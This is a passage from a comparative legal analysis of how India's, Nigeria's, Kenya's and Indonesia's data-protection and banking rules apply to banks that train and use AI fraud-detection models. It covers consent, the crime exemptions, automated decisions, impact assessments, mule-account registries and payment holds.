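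Section 17 also exempts processing for research or statistics, and training a model is largely statistical. But the exemption applies only if nobody uses the data "to take any decision specific to" a person. A bank trains its fraud-detection model to make decisions about particular people's payments, so the exemption would suit a study of fraud trends better.

### A customer who withdraws consent

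In June 2027 a customer sends ₹90,000 to a fake investment scheme and reports it. The bank labels the payment as fraud and adds it to the training set, along with data about her phone and how she typed that day. In September she withdraws her consent for the bank to use her data for fraud detection.

| What the bank holds | If the exemption does not apply | If it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the payment | Keep it until at least June 2032 under anti-money-laundering law, but stop training on it | Keep it and train on it |
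| Labelled training example | Stop using it within a reasonable time and erase it | Keep it |
| Typing and device data | Erase them once no law requires the bank to keep them | Keep them |
| Model already trained on the example | Probably keep it, because withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful | Keep it |

In either case, the bank may have to keep the typing data for at least a year. The 2025 rules require organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for that long so that they are available for certain state purposes. The bank could not use the data for training during that time.

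If the customer asked only for erasure, the bank could refuse for as long as it still needed the record for the purpose stated in its notice, and a well-drafted notice would mention model training. Withdrawing consent would give her more, because the bank could then keep the record only if another law justified it.

Mohan describes a conflict between the Act's duty to delete data and the anti-money-laundering rule that banks keep transaction records for five years. The central bank also requires banks to keep identity records for longer than five years, with no upper limit. The Act resolves the legal conflict by permitting retention that another law requires, and gives the example of a bank that keeps a former customer's identity records for ten years. The practical problem is harder to solve, because a bank has to keep the payment record in one system while deleting its copy from another,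 and large banks hold copies in e-mail, backups, laptops and vendors' systems.

The model would hardly be affected if a few customers withdrew consent. If 1% withdrew at random, a training set with 500 frauds would lose about five. But if the holders of mule accounts withdrew far more often than others, the training set would lose the most useful examples. A bank can reduce the loss by making some examples anonymous, for instance by removing account numbers and rounding amounts and times. That works for a common type of scam, but an unusual payment may remain recognisable.

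State-owned banks may be exempt from the duty to erase. Section 17 exempts the State and its instrumentalities, and the Act uses the constitution's definition of the State, under which Indian courts have treated state-owned banks as part of the State. The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, could therefore argue that it need not erase the training example, while a private bank with the same customer would have to.

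### Significant data fiduciaries and their algorithms

The government can designate data fiduciaries (the Act's term for controllers), individually or as a class, as significant, based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to people's rights. Large banks are obvious candidates.

A designated bank must hire an independent auditor and appoint a data protection officer, based in India, who answers to the bank's board. The rules require an audit and a data protection impact assessment every twelve months, with a report of the significant findings to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* calls these duties an "elevated regime".

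Rule 13 also requires the bank to check that its algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights under the Act. This check is considerably narrower than a fairness test for fraud-detection models. The rule covers software used for operations such as storing, modifying and sharing personal data, and does not mention scoring people. The Act gives people no right to human review of an automated decision, to an explanation of it or to equal treatment. A model that wrongly flags one group three times as often as another might therefore pass the check.

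These extra duties are in the part of the Act that does not apply when the crime exemption does. A bank that relies on the exemption to train its fraud-detection model could therefore argue that its impact assessment need not cover the model. Leaving the model out would be unwise, because the assessment is the best place to record why the exemption applies.

### When the law starts

The provisions that create the Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Those on consent managers, registered companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for the rules on notice, consent, security, retention and significant data fiduciaries. Sections 7 and 17 also start on that date, so a bank cannot rely on either before then.

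IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* reported that the responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted to shorten the transition by amendment. But at the end of November 2026, Mohan still gave May 2027 as the date for full enforcement. The Act also faces a constitutional challenge, discussed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026).

Banks are preparing as if the May 2027 deadline will hold. The State Bank of India has bought the necessary software and hardware and aims to comply by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). Bank of Baroda has told its departments to add the new notices and consent terms to their products and to apply data minimisation. Rishi Agrawal, who runs a compliance technology company, told Mohan that big banks will spend the most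 on changing their own systems to ask for separate consent for each purpose and to stop using data when a customer withdraws consent. Fraud teams therefore need to link every training example to the consent or exemption that permits its use.

### The FREE-AI report

While the government was finishing the rules, the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), was working on principles for AI in finance. In December 2024 it announced a committee of academics, officials and industry representatives, including one each from HDFC Bank and Microsoft. The RBI published the resulting FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) report in August 2025.

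The committee proposed seven principles: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these, though not "innovation over restraint", resemble the voluntary principles that Singapore adopted in 2018. The committee also counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, partly because criminals use AI.

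Its 26 recommendations fall under six headings. Infrastructure, policy and capacity are meant to encourage AI, while governance, protection and assurance are meant to limit its risks. For a bank with a fraud-detection model, the most important recommendations are for the board to approve an AI policy and for the bank to include AI in its product approvals, consumer protection and audits. The bank should also control the model throughout its life, report incidents and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. If an update blocked thousands of wage payments, the bank should report that as an incident even though no money was stolen.

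In its account of the risks, the committee warns that a fraud detection model can flag legitimate payments or miss real fraud as patterns change, and that criminals can corrupt the training data so that the model treats fraud as normal. It also warns that AI systems often collect more data than they need, contrary to data minimisation and purpose limitation. Its advice here is stricter than the Act, because a bank using the crime exemption would have no statutory duty to limit what it collects.

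It also recommended a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI. That is sensible for a tool that sorts customer e-mails, but a bank should not classify a fraud-detection model as low-risk if the model can stop someone from using their account.

The RBI surveyed banks, other lenders and technology companies for the committee. According to Khaitan & Co's *FREE-AI Committee Report*, 20.8% of 612 institutions used AI or were developing it. Controls were uncommon too: 15% reported using tools that explain a model's results, 18% kept audit logs, and 35% tested for bias and fairness, mostly during development. These figures suggest that few institutions could have told a customer in 2025 why a model had flagged them. The survey predates the committee's report, and many banks have probably adopted more AI since.

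### MuleHunter.AI and the suspect registry

The RBI's subsidiary, the RBI Innovation Hub, has also developed MuleHunter.AI to help banks find mule accounts. George (2026), in the Malayalam newspaper *Mathrubhumi*, reports that the tool monitors transaction patterns, such as money arriving from many sources and leaving quickly, as well as internet addresses, devices and forged identity documents. Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the government's Financial Services Secretary urged banks to adopt it in April 2026.

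Once a bank has identified a mule account, the details go into a registry that other banks can search. Four state-owned and two private banks had joined by June 2026, according to an interview with K Satyanarayana Raju, who heads the company that will run the registry (Saha, 2026, *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*). When someone applies for an account, the bank can check whether their name is in the registry and, if it is, examine the application more closely. This is better than refusing automatically, but the bank should still compare identity documents as well as names, because many Indians share the same name.

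The new Act may give little protection to a person whom a bank wrongly enters in the registry. The right to correct data applies only where the person consented to the processing, and the crime exemption would remove that right even with consent. Brazil, by contrast, gives people with a fraud marker a decision within seven days.

The published performance figures are large but are weak evidence of accuracy. ANI's *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026) reports that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, had identified 2.737 million mule accounts and prevented fraud worth ₹9,518 crore, or about ₹35,000 per account. The figures appear in a story about a report by BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection and has an interest in banks wanting more of it.

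The figures cover a national effort, and MuleHunter.AI is only one part of it. They don't show how many of the 2.7 million account holders were innocent, or how the centre estimated the prevented losses. There seems to be no public false positive rate for MuleHunter.AI itself.

### A risk score for every payment

MuleHunter.AI looks for suspicious accounts. The next stage of the RBI's programme, the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, will use AI to score individual payments in real time. In July 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told parliament that the government had set up the India Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation to share fraud intelligence and alerts with banks (The Pioneer's *Govt sets up India Digital Payment Intelligence Corp to contain cyber frauds* (2026)). The corporation, which is Raju's company, will run both the registry and the platform.

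Raju told Saha that the platform will rate both payer and recipient as low, medium or high risk. Each bank's board will decide how much risk to accept. A bank might let a low-risk payment through immediately, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one, for instance by asking the recipient for documents that explain the payment.

For the €900 payment to a new payee in the earlier example, the recipient's rating could matter more than anything the bank knows about its own customer. But a wrong rating would affect the recipient at every bank that uses it. If banks nearly always follow the rating, the company that produces it will in effect be making the decision, as in the SCHUFA case. Indian law, however, gives the recipient no equivalent of the EU right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

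Testing had finished by June. In September, RBI deputy governor Shirish Chandra Murmu said the corporation was "running on a pilot basis in eight banks" and that the RBI was trying to speed up the rollout (Prokerala's *IDPIC running on pilot basis in 8 banks to boost cyber resilience* (2026)). Neither Raju nor Murmu gave detection or error rates. The pilot would be a good time to measure them, before the scores start to delay payments across the country.

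### Holding a customer's money

The strongest protection for flagged customers may come from banking rules. In August 2026 the Supreme Court directed the RBI to set a standard procedure for temporary debit holds, which stop money from leaving an account that a bank links to mule activity or online fraud. The RBI issued final rules on 27 November. They apply to six categories of banks from 1 July 2027, though banks may adopt them earlier, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

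The September draft gave account holders 20 days to explain a flagged transaction and allowed holds of up to 60 days (Business Standard's *Explained* (2026)). The RBI changed the draft after comments, so banks should take the time limits from the final text. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) describes the final procedure as uniform, time-bound and intended to spare genuine customers inconvenience.

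A long hold can do more harm than "inconvenience" suggests. Sixty days can tie up two months' wages and rent money, whereas British banks can delay a suspicious outgoing payment for at most four business days. The comparison is inexact because the British rule protects a payer the bank does not suspect, while the Indian rule restricts an account it does. Still, a fixed limit and a right to explain are clear improvements on a freeze with no end date.

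Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, calls the rules for urban co-operative banks "a transfer of judgement" because these banks can now hold money based on their own assessment. Gupta accepts the need to prevent fraud but doubts that every institution has the governance and capacity to use this power fairly. The RBI's survey supports this doubt, since most institutions had no AI and only a minority tested for bias. A small bank will probably rely on MuleHunter.AI or the new platform's scores, and its staff may find it hard to disagree with a tool that the central bank built.

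### What banks still need to know

India's banks do not appear to have publicly asked the government to clarify how the Act applies to fraud-detection models, and the government does not appear to have publicly addressed the question. The most important open question is whether the exemption in section 17 covers training a model on all customers' data. Banks also need to know whether state-owned banks must erase data when customers withdraw consent, and whether a bank that relies on the exemption must include its fraud-detection model in the yearly impact assessment.

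Many banks buy fraud detection from technology companies. Mohan reports that banks are reviewing their contracts with these companies and that the Indian Banks' Association may have to step in, since some of the changes will take time.

The government could quickly exempt banks from the consent requirement for fraud detection without amending the Act. Within five years of the Act's commencement, it can declare by notification that a provision does not apply to a class of data fiduciaries. A notification limited to the consent requirement would be better for customers than a broad reading of section 17, because the duty to keep data accurate would remain. But customers who had not consented would still have no right to have their data corrected.

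## Nigeria: a new law and two regulators

Nigerian banks can use personal data for fraud detection on the same six legal bases as EU banks, whereas Indian banks must rely on consent or a short list of exceptions. However, a directive on applying Nigeria's law narrows several of the six. Nigerian banks also answer to two regulators. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission wants them to hold as little personal data as possible, while the Central Bank of Nigeria wants them to link more of it to detect more crime.

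The Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) has been in force since 12 June 2023. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. According to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*, the directive took effect on 19 September 2025 and replaced a 2019 regulation. The Act prevails if the two conflict.

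Suppose a bank in Lagos trains a fraud-detection model on data about its customers' payments, devices and typing rhythm, and stores the data and the model with a foreign cloud provider.

### Legal bases for training the model

The Act has an exemption for preventing and detecting crime, but it applies only to a "competent authority". An exempt authority still needs a legal basis and must follow the basic principles, including accuracy. The definition of a competent authority lists governments and bodies with public functions such as regulation, so a commercial bank almost certainly falls outside it. A wrongly flagged customer in Nigeria therefore keeps rights that a broad reading of India's exemption would remove.

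A bank can in principle rely on legitimate interest, but its interest must not override the customer's rights and must be compatible with the other legal bases, and the customer must reasonably expect the processing. The directive also requires organisations to write an assessment and to eliminate processing that may infringe people's rights, particularly if it leads to "behavioural monitoring or profiling". A model that compares each payment with the customer's habits does this kind of monitoring. The bank can argue that the directive targets only excessive profiling, but it would have to defend that reading in an audit.

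Legal obligation is a safer basis. The directive defines it to include a responsibility "incidental to an obligation imposed by law". The central bank requires automated fraud monitoring, and training a model is arguably incidental to that duty. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation is less clear on this point.

This basis covers only the minimum that the duty requires. The directive forbids using it for a "voyage of discovery" into someone's private life, which would probably rule out collecting a customer's phone contacts in case they prove useful. The bank could name legitimate interest as a second basis. The Commission's audit form gives crime prevention as an example of legitimate interest supporting processing that already has another legal basis.

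Typing rhythm needs more care because the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. If a bank uses such data to identify a particular person, they are sensitive, and the bank needs consent or another special ground, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains specific safeguards. The central bank's standards do not mention typing rhythm, so they are weak support for using it without consent.

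### When software blocks a payment

The Act limits solely automated decisions much as the GDPR does, with exceptions for contract, law and consent. But the directive lists these decisions among the activities that require consent. Mondaq's *GAID 2025 Unpacked Series II* says this part of the directive broadens mandatory consent.

Consent is as poor a basis for fraud detection in Nigeria as it is elsewhere. The bank can instead rely on the contract exception in the Act, and the Act prevails over the directive. The bank should record its reasons, because it must state in its yearly audit return whether it relies on consent for automated decisions.

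The Act defines automated decision-making as taking place "without any human involvement". On that wording, a decision might fall outside the rule merely because an analyst confirmed the alert, even without reading it. Under European law, the human involvement must be meaningful. A Nigerian court could reach a similar result through the Act's duty of care, but the definition gives the bank an argument that a European bank lacks.

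Banks must tell customers that they make automated decisions, what consequences to expect and that customers can challenge those decisions. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not expressly entitle customers to know the logic behind a decision. A customer whose €900 transfer fails can therefore demand human intervention but may not learn which feature raised the fraud score.

### An impact assessment that goes to the regulator

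The directive lists 15 situations in which an organisation must carry out an impact assessment and file it with the Commission. At least six apply to the Lagos bank's model: scoring people, automated decisions, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, financial services through digital devices, and transfers abroad. A certified data protection officer must sign the assessment, and the bank must file it before processing starts. For processing already under way, the deadline was six months after the directive was issued, or about 20 September 2025.

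European banks usually do not file these assessments with a regulator. Filing gives the Nigerian regulator a chance to object before a fraud model blocks anyone, if it has staff who can evaluate the model.

An organisation that uses AI must also assess whether its system produces "disparate outcomes", and consider vulnerabilities such as age, poor health, financial difficulty and a lack of digital literacy. It should test the system in a low-risk setting, correct it and test it again, or abandon it if the risk to privacy cannot be reduced. To check a fraud-detection model for disparate outcomes, a bank could compare its false positive rates for new and experienced users of mobile banking.

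The directive's definition of a disparate outcome goes too far because it makes a task unlawful if it could have an adverse effect of this kind. Chouldechova's result shows that an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure of error when fraud rates differ between groups, so a strict reading of the definition could outlaw every fraud model. The directive's article on AI is more workable because its test is whether the organisation can effectively address the difference. A bank should choose its measure of error in advance, explain the choice in the assessment and report the remaining gap between groups.

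### Registration and the foreign cloud provider

Commercial banks and fintech companies are in the highest of three classes of "major importance". A commercial bank pays ₦250,000 once to register and files an audit return by 31 March each year, normally through a licensed compliance firm. The filing fee is ₦1 million for a bank that holds data on at least 50,000 people, plus ₦5,000 a year for each processor (a company that handles data on the bank's behalf). Microfinance banks are in the second class and pay less. These sums are small for a large bank, but the returns give the Commission a yearly record of how the bank uses personal data.

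Storing the training data abroad counts as a transfer. The Act permits it if the recipient is subject to a law, contractual clauses or another instrument that protects the data adequately. Otherwise the bank needs one of several other grounds, for example that the customer consents or that the transfer is necessary for a contract with the customer.

Necessity is hard to show because the bank can carry out a customer's payments without keeping years of history on foreign servers. Consent fails for the usual reasons. The directive also distinguishes a compelling legal right from a business interest, so cheaper computing would not justify a transfer.

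Contractual clauses approved by the Commission are therefore the most practical solution. The directive again appears stricter than the Act, because it lists consent as a requirement for transfers to any country without a decision that its protection is adequate. But one of the directive's schedules accepts approved clauses when there is no such decision. The bank could reduce the problem by keeping names and account numbers in Nigeria and sending only pseudonymised records, although these would still be personal data.

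Banks that break the transfer rules risk a fine. In July 2025 the Commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about ₦766 million, partly for illegally transferring personal data abroad.

### What the central bank requires

The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System, which runs the country's instant transfers, put the financial industry's 2024 fraud losses at ₦52.26 billion. The central bank's response relies on fast contact between banks and a common way to identify their customers.

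Banks must run fraud desks around the clock so that when one bank learns of a fraud, it can quickly contact the bank that received the money. They must also identify customers by their Bank Verification Number (BVN), an 11-digit number linked to fingerprints and a photograph. Because each person has one BVN for all their accounts, a bank can recognise a known fraudster who applies under a slightly different name. The BVN also avoids some of the confusion between people with the same name that could affect India's mule registry.

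The Central Bank of Nigeria published the newest rules, *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution*, on 10 March 2026. TechCabal's *Nigeria's CBN writes AI into its anti-money laundering rules* describes them as the first explicit mention of AI in the central bank's anti-money-laundering framework. The rules require every institution to have automated fraud monitoring suited to its risks. A bank may run this monitoring separately from its anti-money-laundering system if the two systems exchange warnings without delay.

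Several requirements apply where a bank uses AI to monitor transactions:

- Someone independent of the model's developers must validate it at least once a year and after any significant change. Where relevant to the bank's risks, this includes fairness audits and bias testing.
- The model must give clear, auditable information on the main factors behind each alert.
- The bank must define acceptable levels of false positives and false negatives, and justify its thresholds every year.
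- It must have procedures for holding payments that are proportionate and consistent with customers' rights.

These rules are stricter than the American guidance on models, which does not require banks to account for harm to customers. But the words "where relevant" weaken the duty to test for bias, because a bank could decide that its risks do not call for a test, even though it can hardly know this without running one.

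The law firm Templars lists the deadlines in its client alert *Automated AML Solutions in Nigeria* (2026). Institutions had to submit plans by 10 June 2026. Deposit money banks (ordinary commercial banks) must comply fully by 10 September 2027, and other institutions by 10 March 2028. A guidance note came after the standards, according to Alex-Adedipe's *Redefining AML Compliance*.

### Where the two regulators agree and disagree

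The central bank's standards require monitoring systems to support compliance with the Data Protection Act, and many of the two regulators' demands overlap. A bank can use its yearly validation as evidence in its impact assessment. It can also adapt the explanation written for an analyst into one for the customer. The conflicts arise mainly because the central bank wants banks to know more about each customer.

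| Issue | Data-protection rules | Central bank's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The least data essential to the purpose | Link payments to details such as occupation, income range and previous alerts |
| Retention | Six months after the purpose is achieved, if no law sets a period | Keep tamper-proof records for the periods set by law |
| Sharing | Explicit consent for sharing with third parties, under the directive | Fraud systems should connect to fraud registries and external databases |
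| Unequal errors | Assess and address disparate outcomes | Test for bias each year where relevant |
| Software acting alone | Limits on automated decisions that harm people | Limits on software that closes alerts |

The central bank will not accept an anti-money-laundering system that analyses only transactions. It also wants many higher-risk banks to plan a common store of data for fraud and money laundering. Shared data helps an analyst understand why a student received a large sum, but it also makes it easier for staff to use data in ways the customer never expected. The bank can satisfy both regulators by restricting access and testing whether each field improves the fraud model. Occupation, for example, must be linked to money-laundering alerts but may not belong in every fraud score.

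**Retention.** Suppose a customer closes her account on 1 February 2027. Anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to keep her transaction records for at least five years. If no law sets a period for her typing and device data, and their purpose ended with the account, the bank must delete them by 1 August. The bank might argue that it keeps the data to train its model and that this purpose never ends. A regulator should reject that argument, which would remove any limit on retention, unless the bank can show that it still needs these particular data. The directive allows longer storage to defend a legal claim, which would cover records of a disputed fraud.

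The consent requirement for data sharing makes little sense for fraud registries, because few fraudsters would agree to be listed. The central bank tells institutions to apply the "more stringent or risk-consistent requirement" when rules overlap. This does not settle whether a bank should share data without consent, because refusing is stricter on privacy but less strict on fraud. A bank's best argument is that the Act allows processing without consent to meet a legal obligation, and that the Act prevails over the directive. The bank would still have to identify a legal duty that requires the particular disclosure.

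The last row shows most clearly how the regulators' concerns differ. Under the central bank's standards, software may close an alert by itself only if the customer has a low risk rating and no open cases, among other conditions. The bank must tell the central bank about the practice, limit how many alerts it closes this way and report any quarter in which it goes well over the limit. It does not have to give comparable notice of software that holds payments. Data-protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions that harm the customer and contains little about software that clears a customer.

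These limits could leave many honest customers waiting for an analyst. If software could safely close a third of the alerts in the worked example, analysts would save 600 of the 1,800 review hours and could spend them on customers whose money is on hold. The central bank's caution is understandable for money laundering, where a wrongly closed alert may never come to light. Victims of payment fraud usually complain, so the bank can more easily check whether its software closes the wrong alerts.

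The two regulators have ways to resolve such conflicts. The central bank has a representative on the Commission's governing council, and the Commission can ask another public authority for a joint review of rules that undermine the Act. Joint guidance on fraud registries would be a good first step, because banks cannot follow the directive's wording and still warn each other effectively.

### A customer on the watch-list

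The BVN watch-list lists people whom banks have linked to confirmed fraud. Under the central bank's BVN framework, a bank may either close a listed customer's accounts or keep the customer and block their access to electronic channels such as cards and mobile banking. A mistaken entry can do as much harm as a Cifas marker in the United Kingdom, particularly to someone who earns a living through small electronic payments.

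Suppose a market trader lets a cousin receive a payment through her account, and the money turns out to be stolen. Her bank reports her, although messages on her phone show that the cousin deceived her. She can ask the bank to correct or delete inaccurate or misleading data. The bank may reply that the entry is accurate because stolen money did pass through her account. Her better argument is that the entry misleads other banks by presenting her as a fraudster.

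She can use a standard grievance notice to request a decision from the bank within 30 days, or complain directly to the Commission. The Commission must acknowledge her complaint within seven days, and the bank normally has 21 days to reply once an investigation opens. Since she may be unable to trade in the meantime, the Commission's power to issue a temporary order matters more to her than the final ruling. The directive's assessment template also classes a correction as urgent when someone needs it to relieve deprivation.

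Another bank that finds her BVN on the list should not let software reject her without review. The central bank requires documented procedures for examining possible matches, and its standards mention automatic blocking for confirmed sanctions matches, not for every watch-list entry.

### The Fidelity Bank penalty

In August 2024 the head of the Commission announced a ₦555.8 million penalty against Fidelity Bank at a workshop on the future directive, according to Channels TV's *Fidelity Bank Fined N555.8m By NDPC For Data Breach*. The case concerned the opening of an account, not fraud detection. Techeconomy reports that it began when someone complained that the bank had collected their personal data for that purpose without a legal basis.

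The Commission also accused the bank of using processors that did not comply with the law. TechCabal's *Fidelity Bank fined ₦555.8 million for data infraction* (2024) reports that the Commission first asked for a remedial fee in December 2023 and accused the bank of ignoring repeated warnings. Nairametrics' *N555m fine* (2024) reports that the head of the Commission blamed the penalty on the bank's "arrogance".

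Fidelity denied breaking the law. In a statement quoted by TechCabal, it said there had been no data breach and the account opening was never completed because documents were missing. This is a weak answer to the complaint, because an organisation can break the law by collecting data without a legal basis even if nobody steals the data and the account never opens. A bank that trained a model on unlawfully collected data would have the same problem, even if its servers were secure.

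The penalty was 0.1% of the bank's gross revenue for 2023. The Act allows up to 2%, so the maximum would have been about ₦11.1 billion. Infusion Lawyers' *NDPC's 555.8 Million Fine Against Fidelity Bank Over Alleged Data Privacy Violation* (2024) predicted that the case would bring closer scrutiny of other financial institutions. The bank had 14 days to pay and 30 days to ask a court to review the order. Neither side appears to have announced how the dispute ended, so its value as a precedent is uncertain.

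The Commission has since turned to wider checks. In August 2025 it sent notices to 1,368 organisations, including 795 financial institutions, asking for proof that they had registered, filed audit returns and appointed a data protection officer. Such checks can find banks that ignore the law altogether, but they are much less useful for finding a bank that files every form and still wrongly blocks thousands of customers.

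### What Kenya has already settled

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, and its courts and regulator have had more time to apply it. In 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government had not first carried out an impact assessment. The court applied the Act even though much of the data had been collected before the law existed. In 2025 it ordered Worldcoin, a project that offered cryptocurrency in return for eye scans, to delete Kenyans' biometric data, partly because there had been no proper impact assessment.

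These rulings make it risky for a Kenyan bank to train a model on old records before writing the assessment. Nigeria's directive has a similar effect through its filing deadlines, but it is harder for a bank to treat a rule as a formality once a court has enforced it.

Kenya's regulator has also penalised digital lenders that misused contact details to pursue borrowers. In 2023 it fined Whitepath KSh 5 million and Mulla Pride almost KSh 3 million. A bank that uses phone contacts to detect fraud has a better purpose than a lender that uses them to harass a borrower's relatives, but the relatives have not agreed to either use.

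In Kenya, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must notify the person in writing, and the person can ask it to reconsider. The notice gives a customer blocked by software a clear advantage over one in Nigeria, where the Act requires general information in advance but no separate notice after each decision. The Kenyan cases did not test a bank's fraud model, so they do not settle how much a notice must explain about how the model reached its decision.

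## Indonesia: a law in force before its regulator

Unlike Nigerian banks, which answer to two active regulators, Indonesian banks have had to comply with a data-protection law since October 2024 without the agency that should enforce it. The government issued the detailed rules only in July 2026 and had still not created the agency by early November.

### How the delay came about

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law dates from 17 October 2022, and its transition period ended on 17 October 2024 (PwC, 2025). The law left much of its detail to two regulations: a presidential regulation to set up the data protection agency, and a government regulation to lay down how the agency uses its powers. A document from the Mahkamah Konstitusi, Indonesia's constitutional court, quotes these provisions, which petitioners had challenged.

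The government circulated a draft of the second instrument in August 2023. In early 2026 there was still no clear timeline for finishing it, according to the Chambers legal guide (2026). President Prabowo Subianto then signed Government Regulation 33 on 16 July 2026. *PDP Law Updates* (2026), by the Jakarta law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, reports that the regulation was not yet on the State Secretariat's website on 2 September, although copies had been circulating among lawyers since late August. The firm considers the regulation already valid, with sanctions possible from 16 January 2027. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, gives that day as the date it enters into force, so a bank's deadline is the same on either reading.

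The agency has taken longer. *Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), a journal article, attributes the delay to the lack of a government regulation. The government has since issued that regulation, but the presidential regulation is still missing. Officials began drafting it in late 2022. In July 2026 a deputy minister expected it in about two months, and on 4 November the communications ministry announced that the final draft was with the president, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). The ministry supervises data protection until the agency starts work, and has prepared a task force for the handover.

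The deputy minister promised an agency that would work independently but send its reports to the president through the ministry, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026). That could become awkward if the agency has to investigate the ministry, since the law also applies to public bodies.

### Legal bases for a fraud-detection model

The regulation keeps the law's six legal bases, which resemble the GDPR's. Consent is unsuitable for fraud detection for the usual reasons. As in the EU, accepting a bank's terms and conditions does not count as consent, according to an article-by-article review of the regulation in PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

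Legitimate interest is a more promising legal basis. To rely on it, a bank must apply and document much the same test as under the GDPR. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the regulation's official explanation names crime prevention and security monitoring as possible legitimate interests. That covers the aim of a fraud-detection model but does not settle whether the bank needs every customer's full payment history to train the model. The agency could answer this in a regulation or in its first decisions, which the courts could review.

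The law also has a class of "specific" personal data, which includes health, biometric and children's data, criminal records and personal financial data. Religion and nationality are in the general class. This is nearly the reverse of European law, which treats a donation to a church as sensitive but not an ordinary payment. In Indonesia, nearly everything a fraud-detection model is trained on is specific data. The classification still allows banks to use this data, but requires them to carry out an impact assessment and, for large-scale processing, appoint a data protection officer.

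### Objecting to an automated decision

Customers can object to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects or significantly affect them. Because this is a right to object rather than a prohibition like the GDPR's, a bank may let its software act before any objection. If the bank accepts an objection, it must offer human intervention or another non-automated route.

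The law's official explanation lists termination of a contract as a legal effect and refusal of credit as a significant effect. Closing a suspected mule account ends a contract, so it counts as a legal effect. The list does not include blocked payments, so a customer's right to object to one probably depends on what the payment was for.

A bank may reject an objection only if the decision has no legal or significant effect and its system has "very good accuracy" and measures to avoid harm. Nobody has defined "very good accuracy". The model in the earlier worked example makes about 5,100 mistakes per million payments, so it is right about 99.5% of the time, yet about 93% of its alerts are wrong. A model that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. Because almost any fraud-detection model would pass a test of overall accuracy, the rules the agency is due to issue on automated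 processing should define accuracy by the share of honest customers flagged or the share of alerts that are correct.

The right to correction may help a wrongly flagged customer more. A bank must correct inaccurate data within 72 hours of the request, compared with a month in the United Kingdom. But the bank may dispute that a suspicion is inaccurate, and three days is little time to investigate one.

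### An assessment with nobody to consult

The regulation lists seven triggers for an impact assessment. A fraud-detection model involves at least six: automated decisions with significant effects, specific data, large-scale processing, systematic scoring or monitoring, the combining of data sets, and new technology, for which the official explanation gives machine learning as an example. The bank must complete the assessment before processing starts, revise it when the risks change, and record the advice of its data protection officer. Since a Constitutional Court ruling in July 2025, an organisation has had to appoint such an officer if it meets any one of the legal conditions, which include large-scale monitoring of customers.

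The regulation is unclear about how a bank should treat a model that has been running for years. The safest course is to assess the model before 16 January. The regulation allows a bank that finds a serious risk to consult the agency, but banks cannot do this yet.

Banks that buy fraud scores from a foreign company have a similar problem. The agency must list the countries with adequate protection, issue standard contractual clauses and approve the internal rules of corporate groups. Consent covers only occasional transfers involving few people, so it does not suit a system that sends data on every payment abroad. In all, the regulation leaves 30 matters to the agency. Article 223 lets organisations keep processing data in the meantime if they do not contravene the regulation itself. A bank could cite this article to justify keeping its foreign vendor, but it cannot be very sure the argument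 would succeed.

### Penalties

The agency will be able to issue warnings, suspend processing, order the deletion of data and impose fines. A fine can range from zero to 2% of annual revenue, depending on factors such as the harm, the duration, the type of data, the number of people affected and the organisation's cooperation (Untari, 2026, *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*). For a bank with Rp10 trillion in revenue, the maximum would be Rp200 billion. A suspension could cost more, because the bank would have to run without its fraud-detection model.

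A bank can learn little from the range of zero to 2% about what one mistaken fraud warning would cost. The agency has to work out how to calculate the fines, and it is doubtful whether anyone can impose them before the agency exists. However, a violation that continues after the agency opens will still be open to investigation.

The procedure may also be too slow for a customer with a frozen account. The agency has 3 working days to examine a complaint, 14 to investigate it, up to 60 more if it extends the investigation, and 30 to decide. The total is at most 107 working days, or about five months.

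### The exception for financial supervision

Article 15 of the law removes several rights, including the rights to erasure and to object to automated decisions, where this serves the supervision of financial services, monetary policy, payment systems or financial stability. The exception covers only supervision carried out as part of state administration, and it has to rest on a statute. The Financial Services Authority (OJK), which supervises banks, can rely on it, but a commercial bank scoring its own customers' payments for fraud almost certainly can't.

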